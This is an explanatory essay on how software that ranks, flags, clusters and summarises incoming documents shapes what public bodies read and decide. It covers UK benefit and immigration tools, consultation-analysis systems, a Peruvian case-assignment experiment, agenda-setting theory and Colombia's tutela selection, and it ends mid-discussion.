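# How tools that rank, cluster and flag documents shape what institutions attend to and decide

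## How documents are sorted before anyone reads them

Document-sorting tools are programs that order, mark, group or condense incoming text before a person reads it. Benefit offices use them on letters from claimants, ministries on replies to public consultations, immigration authorities on case files, and law firms on evidence. A human reviewer still makes or prepares the formal decision, the act that legally settles a matter, such as a refusal, a payment or a final rule. The software affects which letter the reviewer opens first, which letters nobody opens in time, and which heading a comment appears under.

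Institutions sort documents because they receive more than they can read. In the classic account of this problem, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Herbert Simon (1971) argued that information uses up its recipients' attention, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" and an organisation has to ration the attention it has. In a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he concluded that a new computer or office unit reduces the load on the rest of the organisation only if it absorbs more information than it produces. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, reproduces Simon's example of a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever world affairs were busy. The ministry bought much faster printers, and apparently nobody asked whether officials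 could read the extra output. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist on the same panel as Simon, replied that organisations also need some redundancy, so that a single bottleneck cannot eliminate relevant information.

Agenda-setting is influence over which matters an institution considers, as distinct from how it settles them. For example, a committee chair can prevent a vote on an item by leaving it off the agenda. Political theorists count this as a kind of power, and the dispute over sorting tools is largely about whether a ranked inbox works like the chair's agenda.

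Few governments publish enough to show how common these tools are. Canada's federal government opened a public register of its AI systems in November 2025. The register draws on 42 institutions and leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, counted 409 systems in it. About 86% were for government employees, and a small share were for the public or a mixed audience. Of all the systems, 44% were in development and 39% in production. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, describes the register as a minimal first version that the Secretariat put out for consultation until 31 March 2026.

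The total also includes translators, chatbots and coding assistants, so it is not a count of sorting tools, and Das and colleagues criticize the register for leaving out how staff use the systems. Some of the listed systems do sort, however. The Canada Border Services Agency has a search tool that returns ranked matches and security flags. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system on the list. The federal employment department has one model that identifies unemployment insurance cases in which a recalculation would change nothing, and another that highlights "essential details" for officers reviewing applications to hire foreign workers.

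### The path of a letter

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, receives about 25,000 items a day of "whitemail", its term for post that isn't on one of its own forms. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a transparency record from November 2025, describes how this mail is sorted. The mail unit scans each letter, and software converts the image, including any handwriting, into machine-readable text and blacks out personal data. A language model then checks the text for signs that the writer may be vulnerable, under eight headings that include suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse, and drugs and alcohol. If it finds any, the document's reference number goes on a daily list, which an analytics team assesses before passing cases to the teams that can help. Otherwise, a second tool attaches one of nine labels, such as "change of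 address", and staff send the letter to the right benefit line.

Booth (2025), in *White Mail The DWP's automated letter reader*, reported for The Guardian that the tool does in a day the reading that used to take people weeks. DWP maintains that the tool neither makes nor influences decisions on entitlement. Staff can call up the original image of a letter and judge whether to step in.

The daily list flags certain cases for attention. The nine labels are used for routing, which means choosing which team gets the letter. Other tools may order the whole pile by a score (ranking), group documents with similar content under a common heading (clustering), or give the reviewer a shorter text in place of the full one (summarising). Officials often use the word "triage" for sorting cases by urgency, risk or route before anyone examines them.

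*Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues, 2025) describes most such tools as combinations of two basic operations. A filter takes a set of documents and a yes-or-no test, and returns every document that passes. A sort takes a set of documents and a function that gives each one a value, and returns the documents in order of that value. Search is a filter followed by a sort. A sort removes nothing, but when the reader has time for only part of the list, it has the same effect as a filter. Which documents get read then depends on the cut-off, the point in the list where the reader stops.

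### Written rules

The simplest way to select and order records is to use a rule written by an official. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, does this with a tool named Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The Home Office's description of the tool appears in ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office on a freedom-of-information request. A "business rule" includes or excludes certain conditions and runs over the widest possible pool of records, which managers can narrow to suit operational priorities. The tool lists the results in order of priority and recommends the next immigration action to consider for each. A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation. Staff must still enter accepted actions in the main casework system, because accepting a recommendation does not carry it out.

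A made-up example of such a rule is to select every file with an expired visa and no open appeal, and put the oldest first. The real conditions are partly secret because the Home Office argued, and the Commissioner agreed, that people could use them to keep their own cases at low priority. The Home Office says the tool uses no machine learning, and so has no training data from which it could pick up an unintended pattern. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* links the tool's recommendations to decisions on detention and removal, while the Home Office insists that IPIC only indicates which case a caseworker should take up next.

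### Scores from a classifier

Rules work well on dates and categories in a database, but less well on free text, such as a message in which somebody hints at having nowhere to sleep. For free text, institutions often use a classifier, a statistical model that turns a text into a score.

DWP has one of these too. People on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, write to their case managers through an online journal, and a classifier runs on around 2 million of these messages a month. As DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* explains, the developers began with 53,635 messages that specialist staff had marked as urgent and a random sample of about 5.4 million others. They trained the model on 80% of this material and tested it on the rest. In use, the software searches each new message for a set of words and phrases, each of which carries a weight that the model learned in training. A logistic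 regression combines the weights into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

In the simplest version, each x is 1 if the phrase occurs in the message and 0 otherwise, w is the phrase's weight, and b is a baseline that is strongly negative when urgent messages are rare. As a made-up example, suppose b is −5, "eviction" has a weight of 2.5 and "tonight" has a weight of 1.5. A message with both words gets a sum of −1 and a probability of about 27%, compared with less than 1% for a message with neither.

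If the probability exceeds a threshold DWP chose, the message appears in red on the case manager's dashboard. A lower threshold would catch more urgent messages but raise more false alarms. The software could instead list messages from the highest probability to the lowest, with no threshold, but DWP uses only the flag. Case managers can remove a flag or add their own, and they still answer unflagged messages.

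The quality of the training examples limits the model's accuracy. Specialist staff had marked only messages that contained particular keywords, and DWP acknowledges that urgent messages without those words may have entered the training data as non-urgent.

Some classifiers need no labelled examples. The model behind the whitemail tools treats a letter as a premise and a label as a hypothesis, roughly "this letter is about a change of address", and estimates the probability that the hypothesis follows from the premise. DWP did not have to collect thousands of labelled letters, but someone still had to choose the labels, their synonyms and the confidence level at which a label is applied.

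### Grouping by distance

Clustering starts without labels and uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Human-interpretable clustering of short text using large language models*, explain that traditional methods work less well on short texts such as survey answers because these have few words in common, but embeddings can capture nuances of meaning.

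A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where the top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom line corrects for their lengths. Take embeddings of only two numbers, to keep the arithmetic short. A letter about damp gets (0.9, 0.1), one about mould (0.8, 0.2) and one about bus fares (0.1, 0.9). Damp and mould then have a similarity of 0.99, damp and bus fares one of 0.22.

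Many tools group documents with a procedure called k-means. The analyst picks the number of groups, k. The software places k centres among the documents, assigns each document to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The *Text Insights Pipeline Demo*, an online demonstration, set k at 20 and named each group with keywords taken from it. K-means assigns every document to a group, so a letter unlike any other still joins whichever group is nearest.

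EDICa (2025), a British research group on equality and inclusion, has presented Scribe, a tool that splits long survey answers into pieces before clustering, so that an answer with three complaints can count under three headings. A language model then summarises each cluster. In *govuk-topic-taxonomy-static-suggestions-experiment*, developers at GOV.UK, the British government's website, looked up the five nearest neighbours of each page, without forming clusters, and suggested the topic tags that those five already had.

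### Themes from a language model

Since about 2024, British departments have been moving from clustering to large language models for public consultations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) tried BERTopic, a widely used clustering package, and abandoned it. DSIT's *Consult*, a record from May 2025, lists the reasons: users found the topics hard to understand, and it was difficult to substitute their own framework, place one response under several topics, or supply the context of the consultation.

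Consult, the tool that DSIT built instead, sends a chain of instructions to a language model. The model adds background to the consultation question so that it makes sense on its own, and classes each free-text response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then proposes topics for batches of responses, keeping the two groups separate. A further step merges duplicate topics into one much shorter list, and another rewords the topics so that none expresses approval or disapproval. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the list might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". Finally, the model assigns zero or more topics to every response and gives a reason. Civil servants can edit the results. At the time of the record, the tool was still in early development, with a few test users.

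The Department for Transport's Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), which had processed 200,000 responses by 2025, works similarly. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes two additions. Several runs of language models propose themes, including rare ones that the department calls "golden insights", and officials then read a random sample of responses to correct and extend the list. The software later assigns a theme to a response only if a majority of the models agree. It produces a table of themes with estimates of how many people raised each, which officials use to go back to individual responses for quotations. Local planning offices may be next to use such tools. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports on a pilot, supported by the ministry, in which AI helps to review, group and summarise comments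 on local plans.

### Ten thousand letters

Suppose an office has 10,000 unread letters. Of these, 200 are urgent, but nobody knows which. Staff can read 1,000 today.

Suppose staff can read only 1,000 of 10,000 letters, and 200 of the 10,000 are urgent. If they read in random order, they will reach about 20 of the urgent letters, since a tenth of the pile contains on average a tenth of the urgent ones. If a classifier ranks the pile and places 80% of the urgent letters in the top 1,000, staff who read those 1,000 will reach 160.

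| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 (staff read them today) | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |
| Below the cut-off | 40 | 8,960 | 9,000 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Three measures describe this result. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the tool finds:

recall = urgent letters in the top 1,000 / all urgent letters = 160 / 200 = 80%

Precision is the share of the documents the tool picks that are relevant:

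precision = urgent letters in the top 1,000 / all letters in the top 1,000 = 160 / 1,000 = 16%

The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean, on a scale from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.16 × 0.80 / 0.96 ≈ 0.27

The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low, whereas an ordinary average of 0.16 and 0.80 would be a flattering 0.48.

The ranking's precision of 16% is better than it looks, because with 200 urgent letters and 1,000 places even a perfect tool could reach only 20%. Accuracy, the share of letters that the tool puts on the correct side of the line, is far more misleading. A program that marked every letter as not urgent would be useless but 98% accurate, while the ranking in the table is only 91.2% accurate. F1 treats missed urgent letters and false alarms alike, so an office that worries more about missing a suicidal claimant than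 about opening a letter that isn't urgent should look at recall first.

These numbers are close to those of a working system. DWP reports that its urgent-message flag had a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7% during 2024, which gives an F1 of about 0.26. It adds that low precision is expected for such a rare event. The true recall may be lower if DWP measured it against labels with the same keyword gap as the training data. The same measures apply to themes. When the Department for Transport compared the CAT with human analysts who had worked independently of it, the tool found about 75% of the analysts' themes (its recall) and scored an F1 of 0.75 for assigning themes to responses.

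The ranking greatly helps most people with an urgent problem, whose chance of having a letter read today rises from 10% to 80%. The other writers' chance falls only slightly, from 10% to about 8.6%. But the 40 urgent letters below the cut-off become harder to find. They make up 0.44% of the unread pile, a share that specialists in document review call elusion, compared with 2%, or about 180 letters, after a day of random reading. A staff member sampling the unread pile at random would have to open about 225 letters to find each urgent one, instead of 50.

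## The case that sorting tools assist and do not decide

Institutions that flag and rank documents argue that the tools affect the order in which staff handle cases, not the outcomes. DWP describes its urgent-message flag as a tool for "prioritisation rather than decision making", and promises that staff will reply to every message, flagged or not. On this view, an urgent letter below the cut-off gets a late answer, but nobody has refused the writer anything. Supporters add that older ways of sorting were no fairer, that offices now receive too much to manage without sorting, and that a written rule is easier to check than a clerk's habits.

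### A person still decides

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about councils in England, has been looking at AI for administrative tasks in its investigations. When it launched a virtual assistant for the public, it promised that every decision would still come from "a real person, properly informed and accountable".

Such promises rest on the view that a claimant's rights change when an official grants or refuses something. The official applies the same criteria to a letter wherever it came in the pile, and answers for the result. On this view, sorting can affect how soon a claimant gets an answer, but not the answer itself. DWP accordingly entered "N/A" under the appeals heading of the transparency form for the whitemail tools, on the ground that their output affects neither the award of a benefit nor its amount.

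Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's welfare payments, made the same defence of two machine-learning models. Documents it released under freedom-of-information law describe both as "non-decision making", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. One model looked for potential debts that staff would probably find were not owed, so that staff could clear them quickly. The other flags claims that may be fraudulent. A fraud analyst reads each flagged claim and either investigates further or returns it to the usual process. The agency told the magazine that it had only trialled the debt model and was still testing the fraud model.

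Asher Wolf, a digital rights advocate, called the label "a contradiction in terms". Wolf argued that predictions always involve decisions about which theory to investigate and which target to pursue. The agency uses "decision" to mean the finding that a claim is fraudulent, whereas Wolf uses it to mean the earlier choice of whom to examine. That choice can take up an honest claimant's time and cause worry even if the analyst finds nothing. The objection is stronger against the fraud model than against the debt model, since being picked out by the debt model is usually good news.

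Australia's history gives some support to the agency's position. From 2001, government computers compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their averaged annual tax records, and staff assessed the discrepancies by hand. In 2016 the Robodebt scheme began sending debt letters without that check, and it raised more than half a million inaccurate debts. So it can matter a great deal whether an official looks at a case before the agency acts on it. We can't tell from this episode how careful the officials were before 2016, or how often they disagreed with the computer.

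### No queue is neutral

An office that gives up its software still has to read some letters before others. The obvious alternative is to read them in the order they arrive. If an office reads 1,000 letters a day and has a backlog of 15,000, each new letter waits 15 working days. This treats all the letters equally, but a delay that matters little to someone who wants a copy of a form makes the answer useless to someone who will be evicted in ten days. Choosing letters at random also ignores urgency. A clerk who goes by instinct may do better than either method, or may simply favour people who write well.

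Existing practice can be much less equal than reading documents in the order they arrive. When American agencies make rules, they publish a proposal, accept written comments and must respond to significant objections before they issue the final version. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) says that agencies can't deal properly with thousands or millions of comments, so they already give priority to sophisticated parties whose objections carry the threat of a lawsuit.

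Some sorting also happens before documents arrive. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, point out that complicated procedures have long limited who applies for a service and how well they apply. These burdens fall hardest on people who are poor or less able to use digital services, and some governments knowingly tolerate or even maintain them to keep demand down. Even a pile of applications kept strictly in order of arrival has therefore already been filtered by these burdens.

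If every queue favours somebody, the fair comparison is between a tool and the triage it replaces. DWP's urgent-message flag is faster than the previous process, in which specialist staff took over 24 hours to flag messages by hand. But DWP gives precision and recall only for the software, so nobody outside the department can tell whether it also finds more of the urgent messages than the specialists did.

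The whitemail scanner calls for a different comparison because it replaced nothing. DWP calls it a new and additional service, and existing casework continues as before. A letter the scanner misses should therefore be handled no worse than it would have been without the scanner, unless the staff who follow up the scanner's daily list would otherwise have been working through the rest of the mail.

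#### The Peruvian experiment

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, compared a tool with the human practice it replaced. They worked with OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where team managers chose which legal analyst would handle each case against a regulated firm. A case normally expires if the analyst does not finish it within nine months of the notice of charges. In 2023 the agency built an algorithm to assign cases instead. It used each case's complexity, legal deadline and expected processing time to fill every analyst's list up to a set capacity. The aim was to finish as many cases as possible and even out the workload.

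The algorithm first produced a list of cases for every analyst. The agency then erased the lists for a randomly chosen control group, and managers assigned those cases at their own discretion. The final sample had 1,405 cases, with 39 analysts receiving cases from managers and 56 from the algorithm. Because both groups drew on the same pool, any difference between them should come from how cases were matched to analysts.

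By the end of 2023, analysts whose managers had chosen their cases had finished about 40% of them. The algorithm's lists reduced that share by about 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.6 points, so plausible effects range from a reduction of about 10 points to roughly none. Without statistical controls for the type of case and analyst, the estimated reduction is 4.3 points, with a standard error of 4.5.

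The experiment also tested a gentler form of automation. In a random selection of cases, analysts saw suggested completion dates that they were free to ignore. The dates raised on-time completion by about 4 points (again with a wide margin of error), mostly in cases that managers had assigned. Neither change affected the size of fines, the number of appeals or their outcomes.

Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the loss to information that managers had and the algorithm lacked, such as who wrote well, who knew a given industry and who was reliable under pressure. Managers used this knowledge to give complex cases to experienced analysts. The comparison may overstate how well managers usually do this, since the experiment left them with fewer analysts to allocate cases to and so more time to think about each one. It also concerns who gets a case rather than which case a reader notices first,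 so it is only indirect evidence about ranking and flags. Still, it undermines any argument that software must be better because informal sorting has faults, since a manager's hunch may be unfair and still contain information that isn't in the database. The result for the suggested dates gives more support to the case for assistance, because there the software advised people and left the choice to them.

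### Too much to read

British public bodies reported in 2026 that chatbots were adding to their mail. *Drowning in AI tide*, a feature by Peters in the local government magazine The MJ, reports that one AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* relays a Guardian interview in which a senior caseworker for a Labour MP said that half the emails her office receives involve AI. Deborah Evans, chief executive of Lawyers in Local Government, knew of one complaint that ran to about 200 pages. She also told The Guardian that complaints used to be about two pages long and that most are now around ten times that length, according to Media Drum World, a news site that compiled its summary with AI tools.

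Dorset Council received 2,400 complaints in 2025/26, up from fewer than 800 five years earlier. Entering them into the council's system is a full-time job for one officer, the local radio station Keep 106 reported. In Wales, the public services ombudsman received a record 3,500 complaints in a year and has had to queue new cases, according to Haines's report on a hearing of the Welsh parliament, *Watchdog 'stretched to limit' amid deluge of complaints*.

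It isn't clear how much of this is due to AI. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen UK complaints bodies and found a broad rise, but he calls the evidence for AI's role "circumstantial and anecdotal". None of the bodies seems to have analysed that role formally, and people may simply have more to complain about. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in demand across 11 jurisdictions that officials or credible outside sources had blamed on AI. Officials did so in 58. These cases don't establish that AI caused the surges, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out in 2022.

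The cause may not matter much to an office that has to answer its mail. Freedom-of-information requests have legal deadlines, and councils still have to review each complaint fairly. Peters reported that the Information Commissioner's Office has suggested AI could speed up the triage of incoming requests. David Catling, a specialist in digital transformation, told the magazine that councils "can't throw more humans at it".

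Some councils do manage with human staff, however. Students and staff at Warwick Law in the Community, a University of Warwick law clinic, asked 14 councils in the West Midlands about AI in their contact services. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Local Authority 'Front Door' Triage Services* (2025) reports that Birmingham, which takes around 2.5 million calls a year, uses AI to route them. Wolverhampton took more than a million calls in 2023–24, and human operators answered all of them except those to its payment line, though it was preparing to introduce a chatbot. Six other councils reported no AI in these services, although one of them, Telford and Wrekin, has a virtual assistant that it doesn't count as AI.

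Schmitz and colleagues list other ways a government can respond when demand surges. It can hire staff, charge fees, cap the number of requests per person, require in-person appointments, replace free text with structured forms, or pay people what they are owed without waiting for an application. Governments introduced AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases, added obstacles such as fees in 14 and made small changes to the service in 13. Obstacles are quick to add and have worked before, but they deter poorer and more vulnerable people most. Redesigning a service can take years, and new staff cost money that many offices don't have.

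An office that receives too many letters has to ration its attention, but software is only one way to do that. The best argument for sorting is that it does less harm than the other quick remedies. A fee stops some people from writing at all, while a ranked inbox accepts every letter but delays some of them.

Ranking also does little to address the length of requests. Schmitz and colleagues found longer or more complex requests in 76 of their cases, and a larger number of requests in only 50. A 200-page complaint is the same length wherever it is ranked, which is why some councils are considering word limits or AI summaries. Chatbot prose may also make ranking harder. *ICO issues guidance on AI-generated FOI requests* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's guidance describes requests that misquote the law and need a good deal of clarification. A classifier trained on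 letters people wrote themselves could mistake a chatbot-written complaint about a missed bin collection for a serious legal dispute.

### A rule that others can inspect

If an official sorts letters by habit, nobody else can see the rule, and the official may be unaware of it too. Caputo makes a related point about the thousands of officials who decide benefit claims. If one of them has a personal bias, overturning a single decision on appeal does little for anyone else and probably doesn't change how that official decides later cases. But a court-ordered correction to an algorithm applies to every case the algorithm handles.

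DWP's urgent-message flag made the specialists' reliance on keywords visible. The public knows about this habit because the department trained the model on the specialists' flags and then described the training data in its transparency record. The developers can add the missing phrases when they next retrain the model. In a manual process, a manager would have to notice the habit and then persuade each specialist to work differently.

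#### A public map of comments

Caputo wants to use this advantage in American rulemaking. The Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number in the air quality standard for fine particles, and had to process 700,000 comments. Under his proposal, an agency would publish a plain-language explanation of each draft rule, with a chatbot that cites the official record. A second tool would help people say how the rule affects them, what they dispute and what evidence they have. Anyone who preferred to write freely could still do so.

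Software would then cluster the comments by the issues they raise, producing a map of public concerns that the agency must address. The agency would organise its replies around these clusters. It could give different weights to different kinds of comment, provided that it disclosed the weights. Identical form letters would count as evidence of how many people care about an issue, but not as independent technical evidence. Suppose 50,000 people send the same letter about asthma, and one engineer shows that a type of air monitor gives false readings. The map should show strong public concern about asthma and a separate technical objection about monitors, and the agency would have to answer both. Agencies now use their own rules of thumb to decide which comments get a substantive reply, and disclosed weights would give outsiders something specific to dispute.

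Caputo would also require a "Model and System Dossier" for AI systems that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. It would record what the system is for, what data it uses, how well it performs, whether a person reviews every output, and whether reviewers use their discretion in practice. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. In Caputo's view, a system that recommends refusing disability benefits needs extensive documentation, "while a system that sorts incoming mail does not". Exempting mail sorting fits the idea that sorting is mere assistance, but it weakens the claim that software makes sorting easier to inspect, since mailroom tools would have the least documentation. The limits of the exemption are also unclear, because grouping 700,000 comments is a way of sorting incoming mail.

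#### Written but not public

Institutions often keep their sorting rules from the people those rules affect. Services Australia refused to tell Information Age what its model associates with fraud or whose data it was trained on, in order to protect "the integrity of our operations". The Home Office gave a similar reason for withholding parts of the rules in its immigration case tool. According to The Independent, DWP's internal assessment of the whitemail project concluded that people whose letters it scans "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative".

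Published records can also lack detail. DWP says it tested the whitemail tools on at least 15 invented documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted real letters. The model passed every test, and staff checked its output daily once it was running. DWP mentions precision, recall and F1 scores in the record but does not give the results, so readers cannot tell how many vulnerable people the tools miss.

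A change that can correct every case at once can also make every case wrong. Robodebt's rules were written down in advance, but that didn't prevent the errors. Information Age reported that Justin Warren, an IT professional, needed seven years to win a freedom-of-information case over documents about the scheme.

### What each argument has to show

People who argue that a person still decides have to show that officials open the original documents, have time to read them and sometimes reject what the tool suggests. They also have to show that someone reads the documents the tool passes over, because officials can't correct a mistake about a document they never see.

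Anyone who argues that no queue is neutral needs to compare the tool with the old way of sorting on the same cases, as in Peru. Speed alone won't settle the question, so the comparison should also count how many people get help in time and identify which groups end up further back in the queue than before.

An office that justifies a sorting tool by the volume of documents it receives has to show that the tool reduces the amount staff must read. It also has to show that more staff, better forms and word limits would leave more people without a timely answer than the tool would.

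Written rules have an advantage over habit only if someone outside the office can read them, test them on real documents and get them changed. If publishing the rules would let people cheat, an independent auditor could do this instead, but the auditor would need the full rules and the power to demand corrections.

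## The case that choosing what is seen is a form of deciding

Critics of sorting tools argue that an office can settle a matter by never getting to it, as well as by granting or refusing something. Defenders count only the grant or refusal as a decision. American political scientists made the critics' argument about city politics in the early 1960s, long before anyone applied it to software.

### Keeping matters off the agenda

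In *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that every organisation favours some conflicts over others. Its rules and routines bring certain issues into politics and keep others out before anyone votes. He called this the "mobilization of bias". Suppose a town council takes objections only from property owners. It will hear a lot about parking and little about rents, even if every councillor listens fairly to whatever comes up.

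A year later Robert Dahl published *Who Governs?*, a study of New Haven, Connecticut. He looked at urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and judged people influential if they succeeded in getting proposals adopted. Different people were influential in each area, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) that Dahl had studied only issues that reached a decision. In their view, people also exercise power when they create or reinforce barriers that keep a dispute from coming up. Stone (2006) wrote in a retrospective, *Peter Bachrach and Morton S. Baratz. 1962. "Two Faces of Power"*, that the much-cited article offered a third way between Dahl's pluralism and the rival view that elites run cities.

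The following year, Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, defined the practice of "nondecision-making" as "limiting the scope of actual decision-making to 'safe' issues" by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. A ranked inbox is a procedure of this kind if someone uses it to keep awkward letters out of sight.

Their definition of power itself is much stricter. A has power over B only if the two disagree and B gives in for fear of a penalty that A threatens. They illustrate this with a sentry who orders a man to halt. If the man stops because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the sentry has exercised no power. If the man runs for the gate and the sentry shoots him, the sentry has used force, not power, because the man never complied.

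By this test, ranking a claimant's letter at position 4,000 isn't an exercise of power over her, because nobody has threatened her, she hasn't given in to anything, and she may not know the list exists. Bachrach and Baratz treat manipulation, which leaves a person no choice, as an aspect of force, and a low rank is arguably closer to manipulation. Critics of sorting tools therefore have a stronger case when they argue about what happens to the letter than when they argue over the word "power".

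### A record of what nobody read

The classic objection to studying non-decisions is that they are hard to observe. A researcher can read the minutes of a vote and interview the people who took part, but there are no minutes for a vote that never happened. Most issues that never come before a council are absent because nobody cares about them. A researcher who picks one and calls it suppressed may only be reporting what he thinks the council should have discussed. The dispute was still going on when Bachrach and Baratz answered a critique by Geoffrey Debnam in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975).

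Sorting software removes much of this difficulty because it can log each document's reference number, score, position in the list and when, if ever, someone opened it. In the earlier example of 10,000 letters, the log would identify all 9,000 below the cut-off. An auditor could then draw a random sample of these, ask experienced staff to read them and count the urgent ones. The sample would have to be large, because urgent letters are so rare in the unread pile.

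A log doesn't show why anyone chose the criteria, and it leaves out people who never wrote. Bachrach and Baratz discuss a related problem using the political scientist Carl Friedrich's "rule of anticipated reactions". A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will see them all enacted, but that doesn't prove he has power over Congress. Similarly, claimants may learn that only certain phrases get a quick reply. Some will add the phrases and others will stop writing, and the log will look as if the office had few urgent letters to miss.

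### The argument step by step

The critics' argument can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. An office can read only some of its documents in time for the reading to matter.
2. The order of the documents fixes which ones it reads.
3. A document that nobody reads in time gets a default outcome. For example, a deadline passes or an earlier ruling stands.
4. So the order settles the outcome for some people, who receive no reasons and have nothing to appeal.

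Let K be the number of documents the office can read in time and r(i) the position of document i in the list. Let f(i) be the outcome if a reviewer reads the document, and d the default. Then

outcome(i) = f(i) if r(i) ≤ K, and d if r(i) > K

The order matters to document i only if f(i) differs from d and another order would put the document on the other side of K. In the example of the letters, most writers below the cut-off have nothing urgent to report and lose little by waiting, but the order matters a great deal to the 40 who have something urgent. It also works in favour of the urgent writers above the cut-off, since most of their 160 letters would have gone unread that day in a random order.

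#### Limited capacity

Some offices eventually read everything, as DWP promises to do with journal messages. If the delay doesn't harm the writer, the argument fails. But for a tenant who will be evicted in ten days, K is the number of letters staff read within those ten days, even if they later read the rest.

The order of the letters determines whose go unread. A defender might add that the budget causes the loss, since more staff would mean a larger K, but the budget determines only how many letters go unread.

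#### Order and reading

The second premise depends on reviewers working down the list, and only evidence on their behaviour can show how closely they do. It is also weaker where a document can reach a reviewer by another route, such as when a claimant telephones or a member of parliament asks about the case. However, these routes mostly help people who know how to use them.

#### The default outcome

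The default does no harm if a reviewer would have reached the same result, and it may even be what the person wants. *AI in UK Public Services*, a blog post by Chichet, a policy professional who has worked in the French government, discusses a DWP model that scores the fraud risk of some applications for Universal Credit advances before payment. DWP issued 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, and estimates of fraud and error in them range from zero to £60 million. Applicants the model doesn't select avoid an extra check, while those it selects may wait longer for money they need urgently, even if an official then approves the payment.

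So the third premise is a better description of tools that ration help than of tools that pick out people to investigate. In a fraud queue, the people harmed are at the top of the list. Chichet accepts that targeted checks may be better than checking everybody, but argues that the model has already partly set the "first ordering of attention" by the time an official takes over. DWP's assurance that officials decide on payment doesn't answer this point, because a delay can harm an applicant who still gets the money.

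#### Reasons and appeals

The conclusion goes further than the premises, which show only that the order of review changes outcomes. Whether anyone has to give reasons or hear an appeal depends on the law. In some systems, a person can complain about the delay or apply again.

Critics who call ranking a form of deciding need to show more than that it changes outcomes. A postal strike can make a claimant miss a deadline, and nobody would call the strike a decision about her claim. Critics need to add that a ranking applies a standard to each document. A strike delays letters regardless of their content, whereas a classifier puts letters with certain features first and the rest last. In effect the office has adopted a rule such as "people who don't mention eviction wait longer". If an official proposed that rule at a meeting, colleagues would expect him to defend it. With this addition the argument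 is much stronger but narrower, because it no longer covers a queue in order of arrival.

### Rights petitions in Colombia

In Colombia, anyone can ask a judge to protect a fundamental right by filing a *tutela*, a petition that the judge must decide within ten days. Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) concerns one that a mother filed for her autistic son against a health insurer, in a dispute involving copayments. Every tutela judgment goes to the Constitutional Court for possible review, and the court uses the cases it reviews to set the law on fundamental rights.

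The court can review only a tiny share of the tutelas it receives. In 2019 it received 620,242 files, about 12,000 a week, and issued 404 review rulings, according to *PretorIA y la automatización del procesamiento de causas de derechos humanos* (Saavedra and Upegui, 2021), a study for the Colombian research centre Dejusticia. That is about one ruling for every 1,500 files, although a single ruling can cover several. The number of files seems to have grown since. The court's new president, Paola Meneses, said that 5,000 tutelas arrive for selection every day, according to an El Tiempo headline in the reference list of Universidad del Rosario's *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales, no sustituirlas* (2026).

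Each month the court draws two of its magistrates by lot to form a selection chamber. Law students and court staff summarise cases and preselect some for the chamber, which doesn't examine every file. The two magistrates can add others, and members of the public can ask the chamber to consider a case. The magistrates choose at their discretion, and the law doesn't require express reasons. If they leave a case out, certain authorities, including the ombudsman and any magistrate of the court, have 15 days to ask them to reconsider. Otherwise the file goes back to the court that first heard it, which archives it.

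#### What non-selection means

If the court doesn't select a petitioner's case, the last judgment stands, whether she won or lost. She has no right to selection and cannot appeal against being passed over, and the court held in 1996 that leaving a case out doesn't violate anyone's fundamental rights. Being passed over is less serious here than in a mailroom, because at least one judge has already ruled on her petition and she could have appealed to a second. But she doesn't learn why the magistrates passed over her case.

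People who never filed a tutela can lose too. The court sometimes extends a review ruling to everyone in the same situation, but if a type of case never reaches the chamber, none of them can benefit. This comes close to what Schattschneider had in mind, because the process affects which questions about rights the court answers at all.

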